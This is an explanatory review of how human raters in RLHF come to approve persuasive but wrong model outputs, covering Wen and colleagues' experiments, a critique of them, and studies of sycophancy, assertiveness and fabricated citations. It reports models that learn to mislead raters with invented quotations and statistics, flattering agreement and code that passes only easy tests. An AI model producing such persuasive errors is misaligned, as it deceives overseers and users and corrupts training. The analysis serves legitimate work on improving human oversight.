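# Training and Assisting Human Raters to Catch Persuasive but Incorrect Model Outputs

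## How a rater's mistake becomes a reward

Large language models acquire most of their abilities by predicting text. Developers then train them a second time to improve the quality of whole answers, and for much of this training they have relied on human opinion to measure quality. Companies pay people, called raters, to judge a model's answers, and those judgements steer the model toward answers that people approve of. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

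Some wrong answers are easy for raters to mistake for correct ones. An answer may cite a source that does not exist, or a faulty program may pass the few tests that a hurried rater would think to run. If the rater approves it, training rewards the model as it would for a correct answer. Developers have two broad remedies. They can train raters to recognise common patterns of failure, or they can give raters help, especially from a second model that critiques the first one's answers. Evaluating either remedy takes some care, because raters who have only become harsher can seem to have improved.

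### From a judgement to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method from a statistical point of view, describes the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers for it to imitate. This produces the starting version of the policy, the standard term for the model under training. The policy then writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a separate reward model to predict which answers raters will pick. It takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that raters would tend to prefer. The last stage runs without raters. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become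 more likely. Developers need the reward model because this stage involves far more answers than people could read.

A standard formula, covered in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), links the reward model's scores to raters' choices. If the model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it estimates the chance that a rater prefers A as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Suppose 80% of raters choose a right answer over a wrong one. The best fit scores the right answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, so the other raters' mistakes only reduce its lead. Now suppose the wrong answer includes a neat but invented citation, and 60% of raters prefer it. The right answer then scores about 0.41 points lower, and the policy gets more reward for the wrong one.

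Random rater mistakes do limited damage because they mostly cancel out over many comparisons. Mistakes that many raters make for the same reason are more harmful. The data record which answer a rater chose but not why, so if raters prefer answers with citations whether or not they open them, the reward model will give higher scores to answers that contain anything that looks like a citation.

Two variations on the procedure don't solve this problem. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting version. This limits how far the policy can change to raise its score, but it penalizes good changes as well as bad ones. Other methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the raters' choices, including the mistaken ones.

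Human raters no longer supply all of the scoring, or even most of it in some kinds of training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on automatic rewards, describes checkers that compare a final answer with a reference and others that run a program against tests. These need a trusted answer key or test. Where there is none, a growing group of methods takes the reward from the policy's own majority vote, or from an AI judge that scores the answer against a rubric. Lambert notes that a label from a model costs a small fraction of a human one. Human raters still supply preference comparisons, which matter most for work that no key or test can settle, such as a long argument or a piece of advice. Much of the automatic scoring also depends on people, who write the tests and decide what the key should contain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues,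 2025) sets out an approach at Google DeepMind in which AI systems help oversee very capable systems, so that oversight does not rely purely on humans.

### Three versions of "correct"

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people tend to confuse when they say that a model "got better", and gives each one a symbol.

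R\* is true correctness, which developers want. In practice it means the best available verdict, or gold label, which usually comes from careful people without a time limit or from a full set of tests. Gold labels are too expensive to collect at the scale of training. R^human is what an individual rater with limited time approves. Such raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and favour assertive, long or flattering answers. R^train is the cheap automatic substitute that the policy is optimised against, most often a reward model.

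The experiments by Wen and colleagues show how the three can differ in practice. For programming they used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each, and R\* was 1 only if a program passed every test. The raters, students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers built R^train to mimic them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. R^train had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, which was close to the correlation between one rater and another (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the raters' verdicts and the full tests (0.49).

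The two gaps need different fixes. The gap between R^train and R^human allows the familiar kind of reward hacking, where a policy exploits a flaw in the automatic score. Wen and colleagues recall an earlier summarisation model that scored well on a word-overlap measure while producing barely readable text. People reject such output when they see it, so the damage is easy to contain. Human review offers no such protection against the gap between R^human and R\*, because the output passes that check too. This gap is also harder for a policy to exploit. The policy is trained on R^train and never on the rater's own judgements, so what it learns from the proxy must also work on people. This may happen because a proxy built to resemble raters will tend to miss the same errors, as the APPS numbers suggest. Training raters and giving them critiques are both meant to narrow the gap between R^human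 and R\*, but they affect the policy only to the extent that the next R^train reflects the improved judgements.

Defining R\* also involves a choice about what to reward. *Checking the Checkers* points out that if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning, rewarding a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a mistake. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The gold label covered only the choice, so a right choice counted as correct even if the argument for it was made up.

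### Counting the mistakes

A rater who must approve or reject a single answer can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers the rater approves, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers the rater rejects.

In an invented example, a policy writes 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. The rater approves 54 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The false negative rate is therefore 10% (6 of 60), and the false positive rate is 30% (12 of 40). Of the 66 approved answers, 12 (18%) are wrong.

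The 30% of wrong answers that the rater approves is easy to confuse with the 18% of rewards that go to wrong answers, but only the 18% depends on how good the policy is. Suppose the questions are harder and the policy gets only 20 of 100 right. With the same two error rates, the rater approves 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewards go to wrong answers.

With the same 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, suppose the false positive rate rises from 30% to 50%, close to the change Wen and colleagues measured on programming after RLHF. The rater now approves 20 wrong answers instead of 12, and total approvals rise from 66 to 74. Anyone tracking the approval rate sees an eight-point improvement, even though no answer has improved.

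A rater whose judgment hasn't changed will approve more wrong answers if more of them are persuasive errors, which have some feature that wins approval, such as a confident tone or an invented statistic. Suppose the rater approves 60% of persuasive errors and 20% of other wrong answers. If 10 of 40 wrong answers are persuasive, the rater approves 6 of those and 6 of the other 30, for a total of 12. If 30 of the 40 are persuasive, the rater approves 18 of those and 2 of the other 10, for a total of 20.

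Training pushes a policy in that direction. Raters approve a right answer 90% of the time, a persuasive error 60%, and a plain error 20%. A policy that can find the right answer therefore does best by giving it, but when it can't, switching from a plain error to a persuasive one triples its chance of reward. This doesn't require an intention to deceive. Shah and colleagues discuss a case involving something like knowledge, in which a system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it knows they are wrong. Persuasive errors also include answers that training shaped this way without the system having any such knowledge.

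Research on automatic verifiers is more reassuring, up to a point. *Checking the Checkers* presents a model in which mistakes scale the training signal by J, which is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. The rater in the example starts at J = 0.6 and falls to 0.4. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether this kind of noise only slows learning or can reverse it. In their analysis, wrong answers become less common as long as J is above zero, and noise mainly slows learning. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced this boundary. By that standard, a rater at 0.4 would slow training but not reverse it.

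The formula for J as a scaling factor, though, assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. Persuasive errors break that assumption because the chance of approval also depends on how the answer looks, which the policy can change. In the example, J is positive for both plain errors (0.7) and persuasive ones (0.3), but when the policy can't produce the right answer, it still earns more reward on average for a persuasive error than for a plain one.

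### Discernment and suspicion

Raters who approve too many wrong answers would catch more errors if they rejected more answers, but they would also reject more good ones. A rater who rejected everything would catch every error and lose every good answer.

Signal detection theory separates discernment from suspicion. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the theory applies wherever someone has to tell two kinds of thing apart, so it can be used for right and wrong answers. The theory assumes that every answer gives the rater some impression of wrongness. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and in the simplest version each follows a bell curve of the same width. The rater sets a threshold and rejects any answer whose impression of wrongness exceeds it. Discernment is the distance between the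 centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d-prime"). Suspicion is the position of the threshold, which is lower for a more suspicious rater.

Teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give the formula as d′ = z(H) − z(F). For a rater looking for errors, H is the share of wrong answers they reject and F is the share of right answers they reject. The function z converts a share into the point on the bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0, the centre, and z(0.1) is −1.28. The rater in the example catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of good answers, so d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.81. The example is invented, but its d′ is plausible. People sorting phishing emails from genuine ones in *The Geometry of Suspicion* (2026) averaged 1.62.

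Suppose this rater takes a course on model failures and afterwards catches 85% of errors while wrongly rejecting 22% of good answers. Then d′ is 1.04 + 0.77, which is again 1.81. The threshold has moved and the curves have not. Had the course improved discernment, the rater might have caught the 85% while still rejecting only 10% of good answers, for a d′ of 2.32. Applied to the same 100 invented answers, with rounding, the cases look like this:

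| | Original rater | Same rater, more persuasive errors | More suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 40 | 28 | 20 | 34 |
| Good answers rejected, of 60 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Answers approved | 66 | 74 | 53 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 18% | 27% | 11% |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 82 | 74 | 81 |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.28 | 1.81 |

After the course, the rater catches 34 errors instead of 28 but gives one fewer correct verdict in total. An evaluation that counted only caught errors would make the course look like a success.

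When the rater is more suspicious, a smaller share of the approved answers are wrong, and J rises slightly from 0.60 to 0.63, so the original rater was arguably a little lenient. But 0.63 is the highest J that any threshold can give at a d′ of 1.81, and a rater who becomes even more suspicious will give a weaker signal. Raising J further requires a rater who is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, or answers that are easier to judge. The value of d′ depends on both the rater and the batch of answers, which is why it falls to 1.28 in the middle column of the table, where the same rater judges harder answers. For the same reason, a gain from training raters may not last if the policy adapts to them.

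"False alarm" can refer to opposite errors in this literature. Studies of error detection usually treat the bad item as the signal, so a false alarm is a good item wrongly rejected, which is a false negative in the terms used for approvals. The phishing test in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* follows this convention, counting a flagged phishing email as a hit. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) treats the true statement as the signal, so a false alarm is a false statement that someone believes. The choice doesn't affect d′, but it reverses the sign of the usual measure of the threshold, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. Under the convention in *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, where negative values mean a leaning toward "true", the c of the rater in the example would go from −0.38 before the course to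 +0.13 after it.

Training can make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. Published experiments had reported that the Bad News Game, an online game meant to inoculate players against misinformation, worked. One of these experiments showed participants three true tweets along with the false ones but left the true ones out of its report. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed that experiment with the true tweets included, along with four other data sets. As *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* recounts, they found that the game made people more likely to call tweets false in general but did not improve their ability to tell true from false. The new data in *Mixed News* were consistent with this, showing little if any effect on that ability.

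## Evidence that feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing

The best-known experiment on whether RLHF makes a policy's wrong answers harder to catch is by Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025). They asked raters to judge a policy's outputs from before and after RLHF, then compared the verdicts with gold labels. Raters approved far more of the wrong outputs produced after RLHF. A second team later examined the code and argued that faults in the setup caused much of the effect.

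### The experiment

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues took questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. QuALITY offers four options, but the researchers kept only the right one and the most popular wrong one, so the policy argued for one of two answers. The programming problems came from APPS.

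The policies were small even for the time, with about 7 billion parameters each. They started from Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. The researchers fine-tuned the reading model on 531 answers with arguments and the programming model on solutions to 2,148 problems, then trained both with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The reading experiment was run twice, each time with a different reward model. One was specific to the task and was trained on people's verdicts, made without a time limit, on arguments about QuALITY questions. The other was general and was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and pick the better answer. In the programming experiment, the reward came from the two simple tests that stood in for raters' own checks.

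The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question, too little for most people to read the 5,000-token passage on the screen, so they had to search it for the relevant lines. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. No rater saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

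Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A rater who would have been unsure (50%) about the old policy's wrong answer but was mildly convinced (75%) by the new policy's therefore adds as much to the false positive rate as one who was fully convinced (100%).

Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. In programming, a verdict at full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict at 75% confidence paid $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" paid $2. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure", and they rightly warn against treating the confidence levels as true probabilities. A rater who is 60% sure can expect $5.80 from claiming full confidence and only $3.20 from claiming 75%.

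### Results before and after RLHF

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

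Approval rose in every setting while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues report that the false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 percentage points for programming. In relative terms, raters approved about 60% more of the wrong outputs.

The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained policy failing on different questions. The sampling method implies about 100 such questions in each setting. If each output received one verdict, sampling error alone would make each increase uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. The size of the effect is therefore imprecise, but the increases are too large for sampling error alone to explain.

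Raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, at least on these outputs, rather than simply more lenient. More lenient raters would also have approved more of the right answers, and the published figures allow a rough check of this. An extra approval of a wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while an extra approval of a right output raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. If correctness stays constant, as it nearly did, subtracting the change in error rate from the change in approval rate and halving the result gives the part of the approval change that comes from right outputs. This part is roughly zero for programming, +1 point for reading with the general reward, and −4.8 points with the task-specific reward. Since about half of the policy's answers were right, the last figure means that raters must have approved right answers about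 10 points less often than before.

The raters did not put less effort into checking the trained policy's outputs. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Most raters' error rates rose, so the higher averages were not due to a few easily fooled people. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, where a test across the ten raters gave a p-value of 0.049, against 0.003 in both reading settings.

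In the reading task, more raters were fully confident in wrong answers after RLHF. In the programming task, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75% confidence, perhaps because raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. Raters' comments suggest that the errors were better constructed, including invented evidence that sounded relevant and faulty programs that passed every test the rater wrote.

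For comparison, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the policy for true correctness and had raters judge its outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imitation rewards. In the reading task, raters often chose "unsure" because nothing in the reward had improved the arguments. In the programming task, their confidence became a better guide to correctness. The comparison suggests that errors become persuasive more because of flaws in the reward than because of reinforcement learning as such. It also shows that approval can be a poor measure of progress, since raters barely noticed that the policy had improved. Making good answers easy to check probably requires a separate reward.

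Automatic detection did no better than the raters. The researchers tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes of this kind work almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing on the programs from ordinary RLHF.

The experiment measured how raters perform without special preparation. Each candidate judged ten practice items to learn the interface, and the researchers then dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model, which cut the reading group from 45 to 35 and the programming group from 20 to 10. The raters received no training in which failures to look for and no critiques from a model. The programming interface blocked copying so that they could not paste the code into ChatGPT. The results describe the problem that rater training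 and AI help are supposed to solve, but do not show whether either would have worked.

### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenged the claim that these results came from a standard RLHF procedure. They had wanted to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback, and began by re-running the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward model's scores rose while true accuracy slipped. But the trained policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. Before RLHF, the model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

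A policy that answers this way isn't using the passage. The reason was in the code, which cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, under a tenth of the average length, to fit the model's limited input. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, it judged that the shortened one no longer settled the question in about 86–88% of cases.

The reward models had even less information. During RLHF, each received the question, the two options and the policy's argument without the story, and the task-specific one had been trained on examples that also omitted it. A reward model can't distinguish real quotations from invented ones without the story. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so almost the only way for the policy to raise its score was to write arguments that sounded better.

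The programming setup had a milder version of the problem. A 384-token limit cut off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The same limit applied to the programs the policy wrote, and this may have pushed the policy towards dense code that people find hard to read. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

They then ran a corrected version of the reading task with the general reward. They gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, which required a newer model that accepts longer inputs, Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original had asked for the answer first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

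Since several things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues also tried the new model and new instructions with the text cut as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text clearly mattered a great deal. But true accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone can't explain the original decline. The change of model or of instructions must have contributed, but the team didn't test the two separately. They take the result as a sign that the original finding is fragile, which seems fair.

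The re-examination also has limits, most of which it reports. It covers only one of the three settings. Each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, the most an academic budget would allow. No human rater judged the new outputs.

I think this last gap matters most, because accuracy doesn't measure persuasiveness. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still give more convincing wrong answers in the other 28% than it did before training. If the false positive rate had risen from 41% to 65% in the corrected run, as it did in the original experiment with the task-specific reward, raters would have approved about 21 wrong answers per 100 before training (41% of 51) and 18 after it (65% of 28). Training would have reduced the number of wrong answers that raters approved but made the remaining errors harder to catch. The corrected run doesn't show whether this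 happened.

The original authors replied to the critics that their experiment deliberately models flawed supervision and that the reward model's blind spots are part of the design. They neither prompted the policy to deceive people nor rewarded deception as such, and they don't accept that using an exploitable reward makes the result intentional. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real raters with little time can't check a long article either. They defend the shortened inputs by saying that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They concede that intention is a matter of degree and that people could draw the line elsewhere.

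This defence is partly right. The appendix by Wen and colleagues lists the reward models' inputs, and the story isn't among them, so the paper does disclose the omission, contrary to what the critics say. Readers could easily miss this, though, and the main text doesn't explain the choice. The argument about busy raters is weaker, because the raters in the study could look things up in the story even if they couldn't read it all. A reward model without the story resembles a rater who never checks anything, an extreme case that fits the phrase "standard RLHF pipeline" poorly.

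The comparison run also complicates the critics' account. Wen and colleagues report that rewarding true correctness raised correctness in the reading task, which should not have happened if the shortened stories had made it impossible to learn to be right. The policy may have picked up on clues in the wording of the options, or learned from the minority of questions it could answer. Either way, it could learn something from a better reward that it did not learn from the flawed one.

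### Confidence and agreement as routes to approval

Other research examines what makes raters approve an answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 for each type of error.

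The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, missing more when the text was assertive and fewer when it was hesitant. A hesitant tone led them to report more errors than they did in ordinary outputs, although the researchers found fewer, apparently because hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased, but the labels are a reasonable estimate of what a patient reader would find.

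A separate group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the text seemed. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may also come across as more confident. In an earlier round of the same project, factual errors lowered the overall score far less than a refusal to answer did. Training on scores like these would reward the policy strongly for sounding confident and only modestly for getting its facts right.

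It is less clear whether RLHF has made models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality score. Command 52B had been fine-tuned on preference scores without the reinforcement learning stage. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models come from different companies and differ in size and training data.

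A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3, for instance, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer.

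"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human feedback was a cause of sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred. But the effects were modest, as no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

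In a more direct test of persuasive errors, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and produced answers that either endorsed the misconception convincingly or corrected it. The reward model used for Claude 2 preferred the false answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also mostly preferred the explained correction and were less reliable on harder items. The researchers prompted a model to write the false answers and kept the best of 4,096 attempts, so the test shows how well raters resist strong persuasion but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces it.

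Optimising against that reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score, but other kinds increased over the course of Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. The results support a narrower conclusion, that the reward model failed to remove a fault it should have penalised.

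Newer evidence also narrows the claim about raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often the right thing to do. They used a language model to grade answers in three human preference datasets on how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The share of comparisons in which the winning answer was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. In all three datasets, a tie was the most common outcome.

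Raters often favoured agreement where it was warranted. In the Anthropic data, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena was a worrying exception, with a gap of 23.4 points for the same kind of invalid claim, while in Community Alignment the gap was slightly negative. These differences make it hard to argue that human feedback in general teaches models to flatter. The source of the feedback seems to matter a good deal, including who the raters are and what instructions they receive. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model may still learn the wrong lesson from sound judgements. If most users in the data are right, it can learn to favour agreement itself, just as it can learn to favour anything that looks like a citation.

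*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to a before-and-after test of RLHF. The training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In one set of tasks, called Marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and statements that are literally true but misleading. This combination fits what Wen and colleagues describe. However, more frequent misleading language doesn't establish that a person checking the answers would miss more errors.

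### What survives the dispute

The criticism changes the explanation for the reading results, but not the measurements of the raters. People with an incentive to be right approved many more wrong outputs after the policy's training, and nobody has challenged those verdicts. The reading results now look like evidence of what happens when the policy usually can't find the right answer and the reward can't identify it. Even with correct code, a developer who trains a policy on questions beyond its ability, with raters who can't check the answers, will create a similar situation. Nobody has measured how often this happens in commercial training, and until someone does, the 24-point increase shouldn't be used as an estimate for ordinary RLHF.

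The programming result is more credible. Its reward came from running real tests of the kind raters wrote themselves. The truncated prompts are a flaw, but they don't obviously lead to programs that pass a rater's tests and fail the rest. However, the result is based on ten students and one small model.

The effect is harder to predict for today's far more capable models. They can find the right answer more often, so there is less to gain from persuasive errors, but they also write better arguments when they are wrong. Repeating the human study with a current model and full inputs would do more to resolve this than further argument about the old code, but no such study seems to have appeared.

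There is reason to help raters even without that study. The raters in these experiments approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs from models that had not yet gone through RLHF, although they had relevant experience, had passed a screening and earned more for correct verdicts. Those mistaken approvals would enter the training data even if RLHF didn't make wrong outputs more persuasive.

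## The failure patterns raters are taught to check

Raters who approve a wrong answer have often checked it in some way. Wen and colleagues asked their raters to explain each verdict, and the explanations show some of the shortcuts the raters used, such as trusting quotations that sounded relevant, programs that passed a few tests and arguments that didn't contradict themselves. These shortcuts are reasonable because they catch many wrong answers, but a persuasive error gets past them, so the rater needs another check that is more likely to catch it. Wen and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples show how each pattern works but not how common it is.

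### Fabricated and misused citations

One reading question about open-access journals, which are free to read, asked what effect redirecting funds would have. Both before and after RLHF, the model chose the wrong option, that publishers would have more money. Before RLHF, it supported this with general remarks about lower costs and more submissions. After RLHF, it gave two quotations full of figures. According to the first, a 2006 study by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan found that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy and $16 billion to the US economy. According to the second, Robert Kiley and colleagues estimated that it would add $25.8 million a year to Australia's GDP, or 0.03%. The rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

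Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. A rater can check each quotation by searching the passage for a distinctive phrase from it. Even if the figures were genuine, they would not support the answer, because they concern national economies and the question was about publishers' funds. The Australian quotation also has an arithmetic problem. If $25.8 million were 0.03% of GDP, the whole economy would be worth $86 billion, and the quoted $10.3 billion in government research spending would be 12% of GDP.

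A rater can ask four questions about a citation, and a citation that passes one may fail the next. The times below are rough estimates, not measurements, and assume a short source that is easy to open.

| Question | Check | Time | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search for the title, then compare the authors, year and publisher | 1–2 minutes | A real source that doesn't contain the quotation |
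| Does it contain the quoted words? | Search the text for a distinctive phrase | Under a minute | A genuine quotation about something else |
| Does it support the claim? | Restate the claim in plain words and read the surrounding paragraph | 2–5 minutes | A point that the source later qualifies or rejects |
| Does the rest of it contradict the claim? | Search for the rival answer and read the conclusion | 5 minutes or more | A contradiction in different words, or in another source |

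The last question matters when a policy quotes real passages selectively. In another example, the question was whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science fiction story, are robots or aliens. The right answer was robots, but the policy argued for aliens both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it quoted a passage about people being happy, and the rater noticed that the passage was irrelevant. After RLHF, it quoted lines about coming from beyond the stars, and the rater wrote that it "provides the evidence needed". Searching for those lines would only have confirmed that they were in the story. Searching for "robot" would have been more useful, although it would miss a passage that called the Belphins machines. The lines also appear to be spoken by a Belphin, and characters can lie about themselves.

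References can persuade people who never open them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, review earlier experiments in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. Trust usually fell once people checked the references and found them inaccurate. The researchers also surveyed 192 people. More than half of those who had encountered hallucinations (false but plausible model output) said poor content was the main sign, which is missing when an error is well written and has a neat reference.

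Invented references are easier to count than misused ones because many can be checked against a database. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of computer science references and checked whether the titles matched real publications. The share without a match ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for a Tencent model, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study requested 10 to 30 references at once, which differs from ordinary use. The share without a match rose with the supposed year of publication, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, so a rater with time to check only a few references should probably start with the most recent.

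Some invented references also reach print. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. An average of 0.89% contained at least one invalid citation in 2020–2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The increase fits with wider use of language models, but the earlier rate shows that people also produce bad references without them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with references to nonexistent work at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025.

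Checking only the title misses some fabricated references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a reference in a computing education paper that had a real title and the correct venue but listed authors who had not written it. All of them were prominent in the field, so a specialist might well have found the reference more convincing than a newcomer would. At SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, confirmed hallucinated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

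In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The data came from GPTZero, a company that offers a tool for finding such citations. Ansari classified 66 of the citations mainly as entirely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. The titles usually suited the field, and some of the names were familiar. Ansari coded a mismatched identifier as the main or a secondary fault in 33 cases. A reviewer who follows such a link may see a real paper and look no further, although comparing its title with the one in the reference takes only seconds.

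Some of Ansari's conclusions go further than the evidence. Ansari, who did all the coding alone, gave every citation both a primary and a secondary label. This guaranteed that all 100 citations would be counted as combining several kinds of fault, which the paper presents as a critical finding. The data also cover only fabricated references that survived review, so they can't show how many reviewers caught.

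The reviewers may not have looked. One of the accepted papers listed an author as "Firstname Lastname", which takes no expertise to spot. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The NeurIPS cases are therefore weak evidence of how well experts would do if someone asked them to check. They suggest that raters need explicit instructions and paid time for this, since expertise alone doesn't lead people to look.

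Automatic lookup saves much of that time but creates false alarms. The software used by Xu and colleagues flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million citations. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month reviewing the flagged citations and found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. A rater who treated every flag as proof of invention would have been wrong most of the time. Even an invalid citation may be an honest mistake. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, probably because the citation button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, supplied it. It makes sense for raters to record "could not find" separately from "invented".

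Asking a language model whether a reference is valid worked poorly in the same project. The 13 models judged 100 references, half of them valid, and averaged 38% correct, worse than guessing. The only one to beat 50% was a Baidu model that rejected almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. The researchers gave the models web search through an outside service, which may not have provided the full search tools their developers offer. Even the best lookup tool would show only whether a source exists, and Ansari acknowledges that the NeurIPS data does not cover citations that misrepresent a real source.

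### Code that passes the easy tests

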